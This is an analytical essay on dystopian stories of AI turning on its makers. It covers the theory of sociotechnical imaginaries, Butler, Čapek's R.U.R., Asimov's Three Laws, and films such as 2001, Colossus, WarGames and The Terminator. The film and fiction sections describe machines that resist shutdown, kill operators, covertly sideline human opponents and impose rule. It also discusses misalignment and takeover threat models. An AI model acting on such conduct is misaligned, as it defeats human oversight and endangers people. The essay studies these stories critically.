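# Dystopian stories of human-machine conflict in film, popular books and scientific writing

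## What is a dystopian imaginary of AI?

In the most familiar story about artificial intelligence (AI), people build a thinking machine to serve or defend them, and the machine develops its own goals. It then turns on its builders, who must defeat it or die.

Novelists, playwrights and film-makers have told versions of this uprising story for more than 150 years, and some scientists have offered it as a prediction. Many people now know it without having sought it out. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest to picture a very bad future with AI and robots. Many first pictured *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a murderous machine. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand for the future they had in mind, although only 15 of the 60 reported liking science fiction. The story is more dominant in some places than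 others. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with Japanese fiction, where the machine is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon.

Social scientists use the word "imaginary" for a picture of the future that many people share and that guides what they fear, fund, build or forbid. An imaginary is dystopian when the future it shows is much worse than the present, and people usually pass it on as a warning. "AI" is a loose term. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described it as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, which covers credit scoring as well as the talking computers in films.

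### From desired futures to feared ones

The concept of an imaginary comes from science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea and called each country's picture of the technology a "sociotechnical imaginary". The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed containing. In South Korea the dominant picture was "atoms for development", and the state made nuclear technology part of its scientific and political practice. Jasanoff and Kim use these different pictures to explain why the two countries responded so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

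In 2015, Jasanoff redefined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people believe science and technology can help them reach. "Institutionally stabilized" means organisations with money or authority have built the vision into budgets, laws and research programmes, so that it outlasts any one person's enthusiasm. "Publicly performed" means people act it out where others can see, for instance in speeches and national strategies. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) point out that the revision also extended it beyond nation states to companies, social movements and professional societies.

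Although Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary refers to "desirable" futures, her concept also covers feared ones, so it can be used to study stories of war with machines. An essay on Dutch flood defences from CASTAC (2024), a network of anthropologists of technology, quotes a wording from the same 2015 book that adds "or of resistance against the undesirable". In *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence*, Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer (2026) similarly associate an imaginary with states or other powerful groups spending resources to realise a possible future "or prevent" it. Walton (2022), in *Science Fiction, Technology, Technoscience, Innovation*, includes a passage in which Jasanoff calls science fiction a repository of imaginaries, "utopic or dystopic", that can reveal which harms a society is most desperate to avoid.

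This extension seems reasonable. The American picture of nuclear power included a feared future from the start, and fear of a runaway reactor can lead people to set up an inspectorate, just as hope for cheap electricity can lead them to build a power station. A feared future also usually comes with a desired one, in which somebody contained the danger in time.

It is less clear whether the uprising story meets the full definition. Many people share it, but institutional backing is harder to show, though it exists. For example, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, analyse a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects advanced AI to threaten human survival and wants governments to agree on halting or strictly regulating its development. Hendriks and colleagues describe a Swedish case in which technical experts and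 some policymakers embraced a vision of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the public never did. For most of its history, the uprising story has arguably been in the opposite position, with a vast audience and few institutions acting on it. Calling it an imaginary in the strict sense requires identifying the budgets, laws and organisations that support it. The label alone establishes little because, as Richter and colleagues concede, researchers still apply the concept in quite different ways.

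### Stories, forecasts and arguments

According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only if other people adopt it and start working to make it real. A single novel or film is therefore not an imaginary by itself. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is the standard example of a work that became one. The Harvard Program's *Methodological Pointers* describe it as emblematic of technology out of control, and critics of genetically modified crops borrowed the name for "Frankenfoods". The same story can also contribute to different imaginaries. Richter and colleagues cite a comparison of national AI strategies which found that the narratives were remarkably similar in the United States, China, France and Germany, but the imaginaries, meaning the futures each state was trying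 to bring about, differed strikingly.

A forecast also differs from an imaginary in that it gives an event, a date and ideally a probability, and can turn out wrong. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling wrote in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal that predates the 2009 article, that imaginaries describe attainable futures and also prescribe which ones people ought to attain. A forecast does not recommend the future it predicts. Many people can also share a vivid picture of the future without believing that it will come true. Vicsek and Pinter asked their students in one part of the interview what they could imagine and in another what they expected. The students did not usually treat film plots as predictions, though they thought that milder versions of the same problems could be real.

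Imaginaries mostly persuade without offering arguments whose premises a reader could reject. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that two hopeful 2024 essays by the heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, make the arrival of very capable AI look like the next stage of history. A slower pace and different leadership "simply do not appear" in the essays, even as alternatives to argue against. Barkett's evidence is a close reading of these two optimistic texts, with no data on how readers took them, so applying the point to dystopias is an extrapolation. Still, this way of persuading does not seem to depend on the future being pleasant. The writer of a film about a machine war can leave out the possibility that engineers notice the fault and fix it, without having to refute it.

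A belief can belong to an imaginary and still be true. Americans pictured nuclear power as a technology that might escape control, and at Three Mile Island a reactor core did partly melt. If a scientist gives reasons for expecting conflict with machines, each reason needs checking, even if the conclusion resembles a film.

### Four hopes and four fears

An uprising is only one of the things people fear from AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. The table adds a film or television episode to each pair.

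| Hope | Matching fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | "Be Right Back" (*Black Mirror*, 2013): a bereaved woman orders a replica of her partner, modelled on his messages, and finds that it is not him |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL-E* (2008): robots do the work while people drift about in reclining chairs |
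| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us | *The Terminator* (1984): a defence network attacks the people who built it |

In each row of the table, the hope and the fear concern much the same technical ability, and which of them comes true depends on whether people stay in control of it. An army of obedient machines gives its owner dominance, but if the machines stop obeying, the result is an uprising. Dihal has argued in a lecture that the difficulty is more fundamental than careless engineering, because machines would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those qualities would also give them the autonomy to refuse. For example, a machine servant that can run a household without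 instructions can also decide whether to keep doing it.

That reasoning fits the last row best. In the middle two rows, "control" has to mean something broader, because the machine may do exactly what people ask. A man who prefers his software to his friends still controls the software, but he may have lost some control over his own life, and an off switch would not restore it. People who think of control only as obedience will tend to overlook this harm.

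The classification records which hopes and fears recur in 300 works. It does not measure their frequency or probability, and a fear can recur because it makes a good plot. Cave and Dihal warn that these perceptions may be quite detached from the reality of the technology, but argue that they can still influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. In an earlier essay, available on Brewminate as *Ancient Dreams of Intelligent Machines*, they call rebellion the most potent of our AI fears, which storytellers revive with each new wave of technology.

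### Work, civilisation and weapons

Three fears dominate public argument about AI: that people will lose their work, that they will lose their civilisation, and that someone will use AI as a weapon. The fear of losing work is the easiest to place in Cave and Dihal's scheme. It is obsolescence, the fear they pair with the hope for ease, and it does not depend on machines being hostile. One of the Budapest students illustrated it with *WALL-E*, saying that robots do everything and people sit at home all day, though they need to feel that they are doing something.

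Loss of civilisation falls into more than one category. It may come through an uprising, which technical debate usually discusses in terms of superintelligence and misalignment. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. A misaligned system need not be hostile. For example, a system told to maximise sales is misaligned in a small way if it does so by deceiving customers. The worry is about the same kind of gap in a system too capable for anyone to correct. Civilisation could also fade without an attack if people handed one decision after another to machines until humans made few important decisions themselves. This could begin with machines that obeyed every order, and it would combine obsolescence with alienation.

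Weapons belong in the row for dominance and uprising, but the scheme overlooks the harm they can do while under their owner's control. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. It requires neither superintelligence nor misalignment, and a fairly simple machine that works exactly as its owner intends would qualify. Cave and Dihal list power over others as a hope and machine rebellion as the fear, which reflects the owner's perspective. For the people under attack, a weapon that works as intended is already a catastrophe. Much of the serious worry about military AI concerns working weapons in the wrong hands, and the uprising story, in which the weapon turns against its owner, draws attention away from that danger.

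### Possible, likely or inevitable

Writers often shift between three claims about conflict between humans and machines: that it is possible, that it is likely, and that it is inevitable. Conflict is possible if at least one course of events consistent with what we know leads to it. A single coherent scenario is enough to support this claim, and a careful novelist can help to supply one. Calling conflict likely means giving it a substantial probability, which requires evidence about how often the steps in the scenario would occur, as well as a date and a definition of conflict. Calling it inevitable means that every course still open leads to it, whatever people do, so one workable way to avoid conflict would refute the claim.

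Suppose that conflict between humans and machines requires five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, so conflict would be likely but far from certain. At 70 per cent a step, the chance drops to about 17 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and a second, independent route to conflict would raise the total. But even a 17 per cent chance of losing a civilisation would justify great expense to avoid it, so the case for precaution does not depend on conflict being inevitable or even likely.

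Another confusion is between the inevitability of the technology and the inevitability of conflict. Barkett finds that the hopeful essays of Altman and Amodei present the technology as inevitable, but they do not predict a war. Oldenburg and Papyshev go further and argue that all the main camps in the debate over AI risk, alarmed or enthusiastic, present the path of AI as predetermined. That seems only half right for MIRI. The MIRI text they quote does say that misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity", not that it might be. MIRI's reason is related to instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as gaining resources. But the sentence describes what would follow if someone built such a system, and MIRI asks governments to make sure that nobody does, which would be pointless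 if the outcome were already fixed.

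## Where did the story of machines turning on their makers begin?

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman who was farming sheep in the colony and had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He predicted that machines would one day rule the earth, said no truly philosophical person could doubt it, and urged readers to destroy every machine at once. The letter appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*.

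Others had found machinery uncanny before Butler. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes an 1844 novel by Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, in which the narrator marvels at "machines making machines". Butler applied Darwin's ideas to machines, which gave a reason to think that they might replace us.

### Butler's successors to humanity

Butler's letter begins by observing that engineers had progressed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, in far less time than animals and plants take to change. He suggests that just as natural selection preserves the living things best fitted to survive, people preserve the most useful machines by copying the designs that serve them and dropping the rest. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.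 Butler adds that inventors are giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will in time be to them what intellect is to us, and that more people every day spend their lives tending machinery. He predicts that people will eventually be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler's machines never attack anyone. They have no ambition or malice, and they treat people kindly, as a farmer treats his stock, because they need people to feed, repair and breed them. That might change if machines could reproduce unaided, which Butler thought a remote prospect. The only violence he proposes is a human "war to the death" against the machines. He adds that if his readers find such a war impossible, this proves that their servitude has already begun. That doesn't follow, since people may refuse to destroy machines simply because they find them useful.

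The argument also has a weakness. A breeder who selects dogs for obedience gets obedient dogs, so selecting machines for usefulness ought to produce better servants. Butler answered this in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a country that has given up machinery. In it, a professor argues that machines gain control by serving well, so that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Anyone who fails to improve his machines falls behind his competitors, so each improvement benefits somebody, even if all of them together harm everybody. The professor says people come to depend on machines so heavily that they would die out within six weeks if they lost every tool and garment at once. As Taylor and Dorin explain, Butler now held that machines could reproduce without each one copying itself, as long as machines as a group make other machines, much as a plant can rely on bees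 for pollination. The professor convinces his countrymen, and they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after a long argument over a washerwoman's mangle.

It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. The mangle is a joke, and in 1865 he had sent *The Press* another piece, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), in which he called it a mistake to treat machines as living rivals and described them as extra limbs. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view machines enlarge their owners, and the division that matters is between rich and poor, because the rich can afford more limbs. Butler thought the two differed more in this respect than any two races did. He continued to use both views, and recalled in a later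 preface that the second article had become the basis of several pages of *Erewhon*.

Other Victorians wrote about evolving machines without calling for war against them. Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a Cambridge debating club. His machine has a brain of wheels joined by bands. The bands tighten whenever two wheels turn together, so the machine learns to associate one thing with another. It might also build slightly varied copies of itself, and natural selection would favour the copies best at finding fuel. Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind a mechanism could account for, and he predicted no takeover. His paper was not printed until 1994, so it can have had little influence on the story. George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) is a dialogue in which self-reproducing machines leave people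 unemployed and feeble in mind and body. Her narrator says such ideas "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs", although Butler suspected Eliot of taking them from *Erewhon*. E. M. Forster later acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, which includes "The Machine Stops" (1909), and the mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in 1951 when he predicted that machines would take control.

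### Čapek's artificial workers

Butler's machines have no grievance against people, but the artificial workers in a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek have several. The play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot". The English version of 1923 is set at a factory on a remote island. Old Rossum, a physiologist, had discovered a substance that behaved like living matter and tried to make a man out of it to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, saw a business in it. He left out everything that does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano, because he reasoned that the best worker, in practical terms, is the cheapest one. By the time the play begins, a robot costs 150 dollars and replaces two and a half workmen.

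Harry Domin, the general manager, expects robots to abolish poverty and free everyone from labour. Alquist, the company's builder, points out that all the world's workers will be unemployed. Helena Glory arrives on behalf of a Humanity League that wants to liberate the robots, but learns that they enjoy nothing and would have no use for wages. She marries Domin.

Ten years later, workers in America have revolted against the robots and smashed them, and people have armed the robots to put down the revolt. Governments have bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory. Women have stopped having children. At Helena's request, the factory's chief physiologist, Dr Gall, has secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable and more like people. She hoped that such robots would understand people and be unable to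 hate them. One of these robots, Radius, refuses to work and tells her that he wants to be "master over people". She saves him from the stamping mill, where the factory destroys defective robots, and he goes on to lead the attack on the island. The robots issue a manifesto ordering robots to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and return promptly to work.

Robots wear out after about twenty years and cannot reproduce, and only Rossum's manuscript explains how to make more, so the besieged managers vote to trade it for safe passage by sea. One of them, Busman, suggests shelling the factory once they are aboard, which Domin rejects as cheating. Then Helena confesses that she burned the manuscript that morning to put an end to the factory and the childlessness she blamed on it. Busman tries to buy the robots off with half a billion in cash and dies on a railing that his colleagues have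 electrified. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom Radius spares because "he works with his hands like the Robots". A year later the robots are dying out and beg Alquist for a formula he never knew. Two of them, Primus and a robot also named Helena, each offer to die in the other's place, and he sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

Čapek's characters disagree about why the robots revolted. Gall blames the alterations he made to them. Busman objects that only one robot in a million was altered, and blames the sheer number of robots, which the factory increased because customers kept ordering more. Alquist blames profit. The play supports all three to some extent. Gall's robots supplied the leaders, but they had an army only because governments had armed the rest, and the factory kept expanding because its shareholders ignored the universities that petitioned for limits.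 The revolt depends on a series of human decisions, any of which could have gone differently, so the play is a poor fit for its later use as a parable of inevitable rebellion.

*R.U.R.* can reasonably be read as a play about workers. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs (Jordan, *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*). Čapek told readers of Lidové noviny (1933) that he had first considered calling his artificial workers "Labori", until his brother Josef suggested "robots". In the play, Domin's remedy for the revolt is to build "National Robots" of different colours and languages, so that robots from rival factories will hate each other and never unite. An audience in the Europe of 1921 could hardly have missed the reference. Čapek rejected reading the robots as machines. In a 1935 column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996),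 he wrote that they came from chemistry and had no cogwheels in them. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people or that rebellion could awaken in them.

Čapek did not simply defend the workers, though. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) argues that the robot leader Radius uses the language of the group to gain power for himself, and compares him with Čapek's unflattering portraits of communist leaders. English-speaking audiences had less chance to notice this because the 1923 version dropped a second robot leader, Damon, who believes in sacrifice for the common good, and gave some of his lines to Radius. On balance, *R.U.R.* seems to be about what happens when employers value people only for their output, with robots as the extreme case. But the public took it as a play about machines, and Čapek conceded in his column that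 he had lost the argument.

### Evolution in the American magazines

American science fiction magazines took up both ideas in the 1920s and 1930s. In "Automata" (*Weird Tales*, 1929), the British writer S. Fowler Wright imagined machines that design their own offspring and no longer need people to service them. His story removes the mutual dependence that keeps the machines kind in Butler's letter. He presented their takeover as the inevitable next stage of evolution. Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933) treats the same idea as comedy. Its alien robots are amused that humans feed and tend machines while believing themselves the masters.

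John W. Campbell, who became the most influential editor in the field, told a different story in "The Last Evolution" (1932). People and intelligent machines live together in peace, with human creativity complementing machine logic, until invaders from another solar system attack the Earth. The machines design a series of increasingly capable machines to resist them, and the last one drives the invaders off. By then the aliens have wiped out humanity, though the last two people took comfort in thinking of the machines as "the children of men". The machines inherit the Earth without ever turning on their makers, whereas later writers often treat the two events as one.

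Taylor and Dorin find that most of the writers they review saw ever more intelligent machines as inevitable, and that only Čapek seriously explored whether people might control how robots reproduce. Their survey shows that the story of machines replacing humans was well established before electronic computers existed. It cannot show what share of robot stories ended in revolt, because they chose works about self-reproducing and evolving machines and searched mainly in English. After the Second World War, writers continued to imagine machines that redesign themselves, as Philip K. Dick did in "Second Variety" (1953).

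### Frankenstein and the Three Laws

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is older than all of these works, and people often name it as the source of the whole tradition. Jordan considers the novel a substantial influence on *R.U.R.*, because in both works a flawed relationship between maker and creature drives the plot and ends in bloodshed. The fear of reproduction is also in Shelley's novel, where Victor Frankenstein agrees to make his creature a mate, then tears her apart because the pair might breed a race that threatens humanity.

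But Victor builds a single being out of human and animal remains, not a machine, and it neither leads an uprising nor replaces mankind. Victor could also have prevented what makes it violent. He abandons it on the night it comes to life, everyone it approaches drives it away, and it tells him, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." A reader could fairly conclude that the neglect was to blame. The idea that machines will surpass us comes from Butler and Darwin, and the mass revolt of a servant class comes from Čapek. The modern uprising story combines these with Shelley's guilty maker, but usually leaves out her explanation of why the creature turned violent.

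By about 1940 the combination had become a cliché, and it annoyed Isaac Asimov, a young American chemist who wrote for Campbell's magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. He was tired of plots in which a scientist builds a robot and the robot destroys him. He later called the expectation behind them the "Frankenstein complex", and he answered it as an engineer might. Knives have hilts and stairs have banisters, so the makers of robots would build in safeguards too. His story "Runaround" (1942) sets them out as the Three Laws of Robotics:

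1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

Asimov credited Campbell with formulating the Three Laws of Robotics, and Campbell replied that he had only picked them out of Asimov's own stories. The laws changed what a robot story could be about. A robot in Asimov's early fiction seldom wants to harm anyone, and the characters try to work out why a machine that follows its rules is behaving strangely.

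The plots, however, depend on the laws going wrong, because a story about a safeguard that always works would be dull. In "Runaround" two men on Mercury casually send an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The weak order pulls the robot forward and an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation pushes it back, so it circles the pool until one of the men risks his life, which triggers the First Law. The robot in "Liar!" (1941) can read minds and tells people comforting falsehoods, because it counts hurt feelings as harm. Asimov later remarked with relief that he could always find a new angle in the laws' 61 words.

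"Little Lost Robot" (1947) comes closest to the old plot. Engineers have weakened the First Law in a few robots to stop them from dragging scientists away from mild radiation. An exasperated man tells one of these robots to get lost, and it hides among 62 normal robots that look just like it. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is alarmed, and a colleague accuses her of a Frankenstein complex. She replies that all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and that only the First Law keeps robots obedient. She is proved right when she exposes the robot and it moves to attack her. Calvin thus expects much the same rebellion as the writers Asimov was answering, but trusts an engineered safeguard to prevent it.

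In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot*, great computers called the Machines manage the world economy. They have begun to make small errors that deprive their human opponents of jobs and influence. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and they now protect humanity by keeping themselves in charge. She is delighted because there will be no more wars: "Only the Machines, from now on, are inevitable!" Asimov had set out to refute the story of the rebellious robot, but following his own laws strictly led him to the kindly rule of machines that Butler had predicted in 1863.

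## How do films tell the story of a war with machines?

Films about a war with machines tend to follow the same five steps. People let a machine make a decision they used to make themselves, often about nuclear weapons. The machine becomes aware of itself, or interprets its orders in a way nobody intended. It comes to see people as a threat and attacks them, and a small group fights back. The enemy in these films is often a single computer that people have trusted with too much, rather than an exploited workforce like Čapek's rebels.

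Few of the famous films contain all five steps. In several, the machine does roughly what somebody told it to do, and in nearly all, the audience can identify a decision that would have prevented the disaster.

### Machines that follow orders

In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), Joh Fredersen rules a city whose workers tend its machines underground. The inventor Rotwang has built a robot to replace Hel, a woman he loved, who left him for Fredersen and died giving birth to Fredersen's son Freder. Fredersen tells Rotwang to make the robot look like Maria, who preaches patience to the workers, so that it can discredit her. Rotwang agrees, but uses the robot to ruin Fredersen out of revenge. The robot incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep the city running, and the district where their children live floods. Freder and the real Maria rescue the children, and a crowd burns the robot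 at the stake.

The robot in *Metropolis* acts on its makers' malice and has no motive of its own. Either maker could have prevented the disaster by leaving Maria alone. Lang also resolves the conflict through people, by having Freder persuade his father and the workers' foreman to shake hands.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is a clear example of a story about a machine that takes its orders too literally. Charles Forbin, an American scientist, builds a computer to control his country's nuclear missiles and prevent war. He seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it, and deliberately leaves out an off switch because an enemy could use it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two demand a permanent link. When the governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other side's territory to force them to restore it. Colossus has conspirators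 shot, and it sets off warheads in their silos after catching engineers disabling them. Finally, it offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and "the peace of unburied death". Forbin refuses to submit, but the film ends without any sign that he can win.

In *WarGames* (1983), a film that alarmed Ronald Reagan, Air Force officers automate their missiles after some launch crews refuse to turn their keys during an exercise. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, breaks into the new computer and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The critics in ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) point out that the computer does not recognise the difference between a game and real life. It keeps trying to win after David has stopped playing, and begins working out the real launch codes. David and the computer's designer get it to play noughts and crosses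 against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every possible nuclear war and gives up. The film makes the launch crews' reluctance look like a safeguard that the Air Force should have kept.

### Machines that defend themselves

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a supposedly perfect record. It predicts that a part of the ship's antenna will fail, but the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole and the three crew members who are in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece while it tells him that it is afraid.

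No one in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* states HAL's motive, but HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, and a recorded message later reveals that only HAL knew its real purpose. Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains that HAL could not reconcile its duty to report accurately with an order to keep a secret from the crew. On that reading, the mission planners could have prevented the deaths by telling the astronauts the truth. Little in the film suggests spite, although ABC News describes HAL as killing "maliciously".

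James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) tells the best-known version of the story. Cyberdyne Systems, a private company, builds the defence network Skynet for the American military. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, explains that the network "got smart", saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), by contrast, Skynet acts in self-defence, and its operators' panic helps to cause the war. Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997, the Judgment Day of the title, and its frightened operators try to switch it off. It responds by firing missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

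*The Terminator* (1984) suggests that the future is fixed. Reese comes back to protect Sarah Connor, the mother of the future resistance leader John Connor, and turns out to be John's father, so the war leads to the birth of the man who wins it. *Terminator 2* (1991) rejects this idea. Its characters repeat a message from John that there is no fate but what we make for ourselves, and Sarah carves "No fate" into a table. She sets out to kill Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, but cannot bring herself to shoot him in front of his family. Once Dyson learns what his research will cause, he helps to destroy it and dies in the process. The film ends with Sarah somewhat hopeful about an unknown future. Preventing the war made further sequels harder to sell, and *Terminator 3* (2003) brought it back, with a Terminator telling John that Judgment Day is inevitable.

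In the Wachowskis' *The Matrix* (1999), people have already lost the war. Machines keep them in pods for energy and occupy their minds with a simulation of ordinary life. Morpheus, a rebel leader, says that humanity created the machines and that nobody knows who struck first, but that people darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines therefore need another source of energy, but one of their agents is also disgusted by human beings, whom he calls a disease. In *The Animatrix*, a 2003 companion film, human governments bear most of the blame because they reject the machines' offers of peace and then attack them. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) suggests another reading, in which the Matrix resembles a bureaucracy that absorbs its critics and uses their objections to improve itself.

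*Ex Machina* (2014) confines the conflict to one house. Nathan, the billionaire head of a search company, builds a robot called Ava and invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to judge whether she is conscious. Nathan intends to wipe her memory and build a better model. Like any prisoner, Ava wants to get out. She wins Caleb's sympathy, and he disables the locks. She then kills Nathan with another robot's help and leaves Caleb trapped inside. Colleagues or an inspector might have stopped Nathan earlier, but he works alone, as film scientists often do. The University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI* reports on a study of 142 influential AI films. The researchers argue that *Ex Machina* is among those that promote an image of AI as the work of lone male geniuses. Of the AI scientists and engineers on screen, 92 per cent were men.

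| Film | People hand over a decision | Machine becomes aware or reinterprets orders | It sees people as a threat | It attacks | A few resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Metropolis* | No | No, it serves Rotwang | No | Through a mob | Yes |
| *2001* | Control of the ship | Probably reinterprets | Yes | Yes | One astronaut |
| *Colossus* | Nuclear launch | Reinterprets | As an obstacle | Yes | Yes, without success |
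| *WarGames* | Nuclear launch | Cannot tell war from a game | No | Almost | Yes |
| *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | Nuclear defence | Becomes aware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Matrix* | Not shown | Becomes aware | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| *Ex Machina* | No | Apparently aware from the start | Yes, her captor | Kills one man | No |

Only the *Terminator* films clearly contain all five steps, although *2001* comes close. The scheme is a better description of the plot that people remember than of the films as a group.

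### Why films need a villain

Megan's *From Villains to Allies* gives drama's need for conflict as one reason why AI on screen is so often villainous. Films also need something to show. Skynet is software, so Cameron gave it metal skeletons with red eyes and an assassin who looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger. The Entity, the enemy in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, is a program with no body, and the characters spend much of *The Final Reckoning* (2025) explaining its plans to one another. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* describes it as a dull villain with a master plan and little else.

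A film has to make the machines' motive clear within two hours. Viewers immediately understand fear of death, revenge or a wish for freedom, and *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) identifies the desire to survive as a common source of conflict in robot films. The heroes also need a chance of winning, so in the *Terminator* films Skynet fights a guerrilla army for decades and loses, even though it has nuclear weapons, automated factories and a time machine.

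Researchers who take an AI takeover seriously usually describe a less cinematic one, in which the harm is a by-product of some other goal and the system need not hate or fear anyone. They also expect a very capable system to win or fail quickly, with no need for humanoid soldiers. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who accepts that AI could do a lot of harm but says the way it happens "will not be anything like what's in these movies". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the tendency to favour scenarios that would make a good plot "good-story bias".

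The older films are sometimes closer to the research than the famous ones. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Forbin wants his computer to keep the peace, and it does so by imposing a dictatorship. The computer in *WarGames* tries to win a game that its operators never meant it to play for real. Both are recognisable cases of misalignment, and neither plot depends on the machine becoming self-aware.

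### Films without a war

Other films use similar machines to tell a different story. *WALL-E* (2008) includes a small mutiny in which AUTO, the autopilot of the ship where humanity lives, tries to stop the captain from returning to Earth. But AUTO is obeying a secret order that a human executive gave centuries earlier, when he believed the planet was beyond saving. The captain struggles to his feet and switches AUTO off. The more serious problem in the film is that people had stopped wanting to be in charge, and AUTO had not forced this on them.

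In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that outgrows him. She tells him that she is talking to thousands of other people and loves hundreds of them, and she eventually leaves with the other operating systems. The machines far exceed their users and lose interest in staying, but they never attack anyone, an outcome that stories of machine uprisings don't allow for.

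In *Bicentennial Man* (1999), based on a story by Asimov, a household robot named Andrew asks his owner for freedom and spends two centuries becoming more like a person. He petitions a world legislature to recognise him as human, and gives up his immortality to qualify. Unlike Čapek's robots, who demand power over people, Andrew wants people to accept him as one of them. The film is sentimental, but it shows a machine and its owners settling a conflict of interest by argument and law.

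### How often is the machine hostile?

Nobody seems to have reliably counted how often films cast AI as the enemy. The largest attempt, an article by Stat Significant, used a model trained to find AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify them as friend or foe. About half were villains, and that share had stayed much the same for seventy years. AI now appears in nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films. However, the article gives no error rate for the model, and its figures for the early decades must rest on few films, since the number with AI characters rose sharply only in the 1980s and 2010s. It is also unclear how a model should classify *Terminator 2*, in which a heroic machine fights a murderous one.

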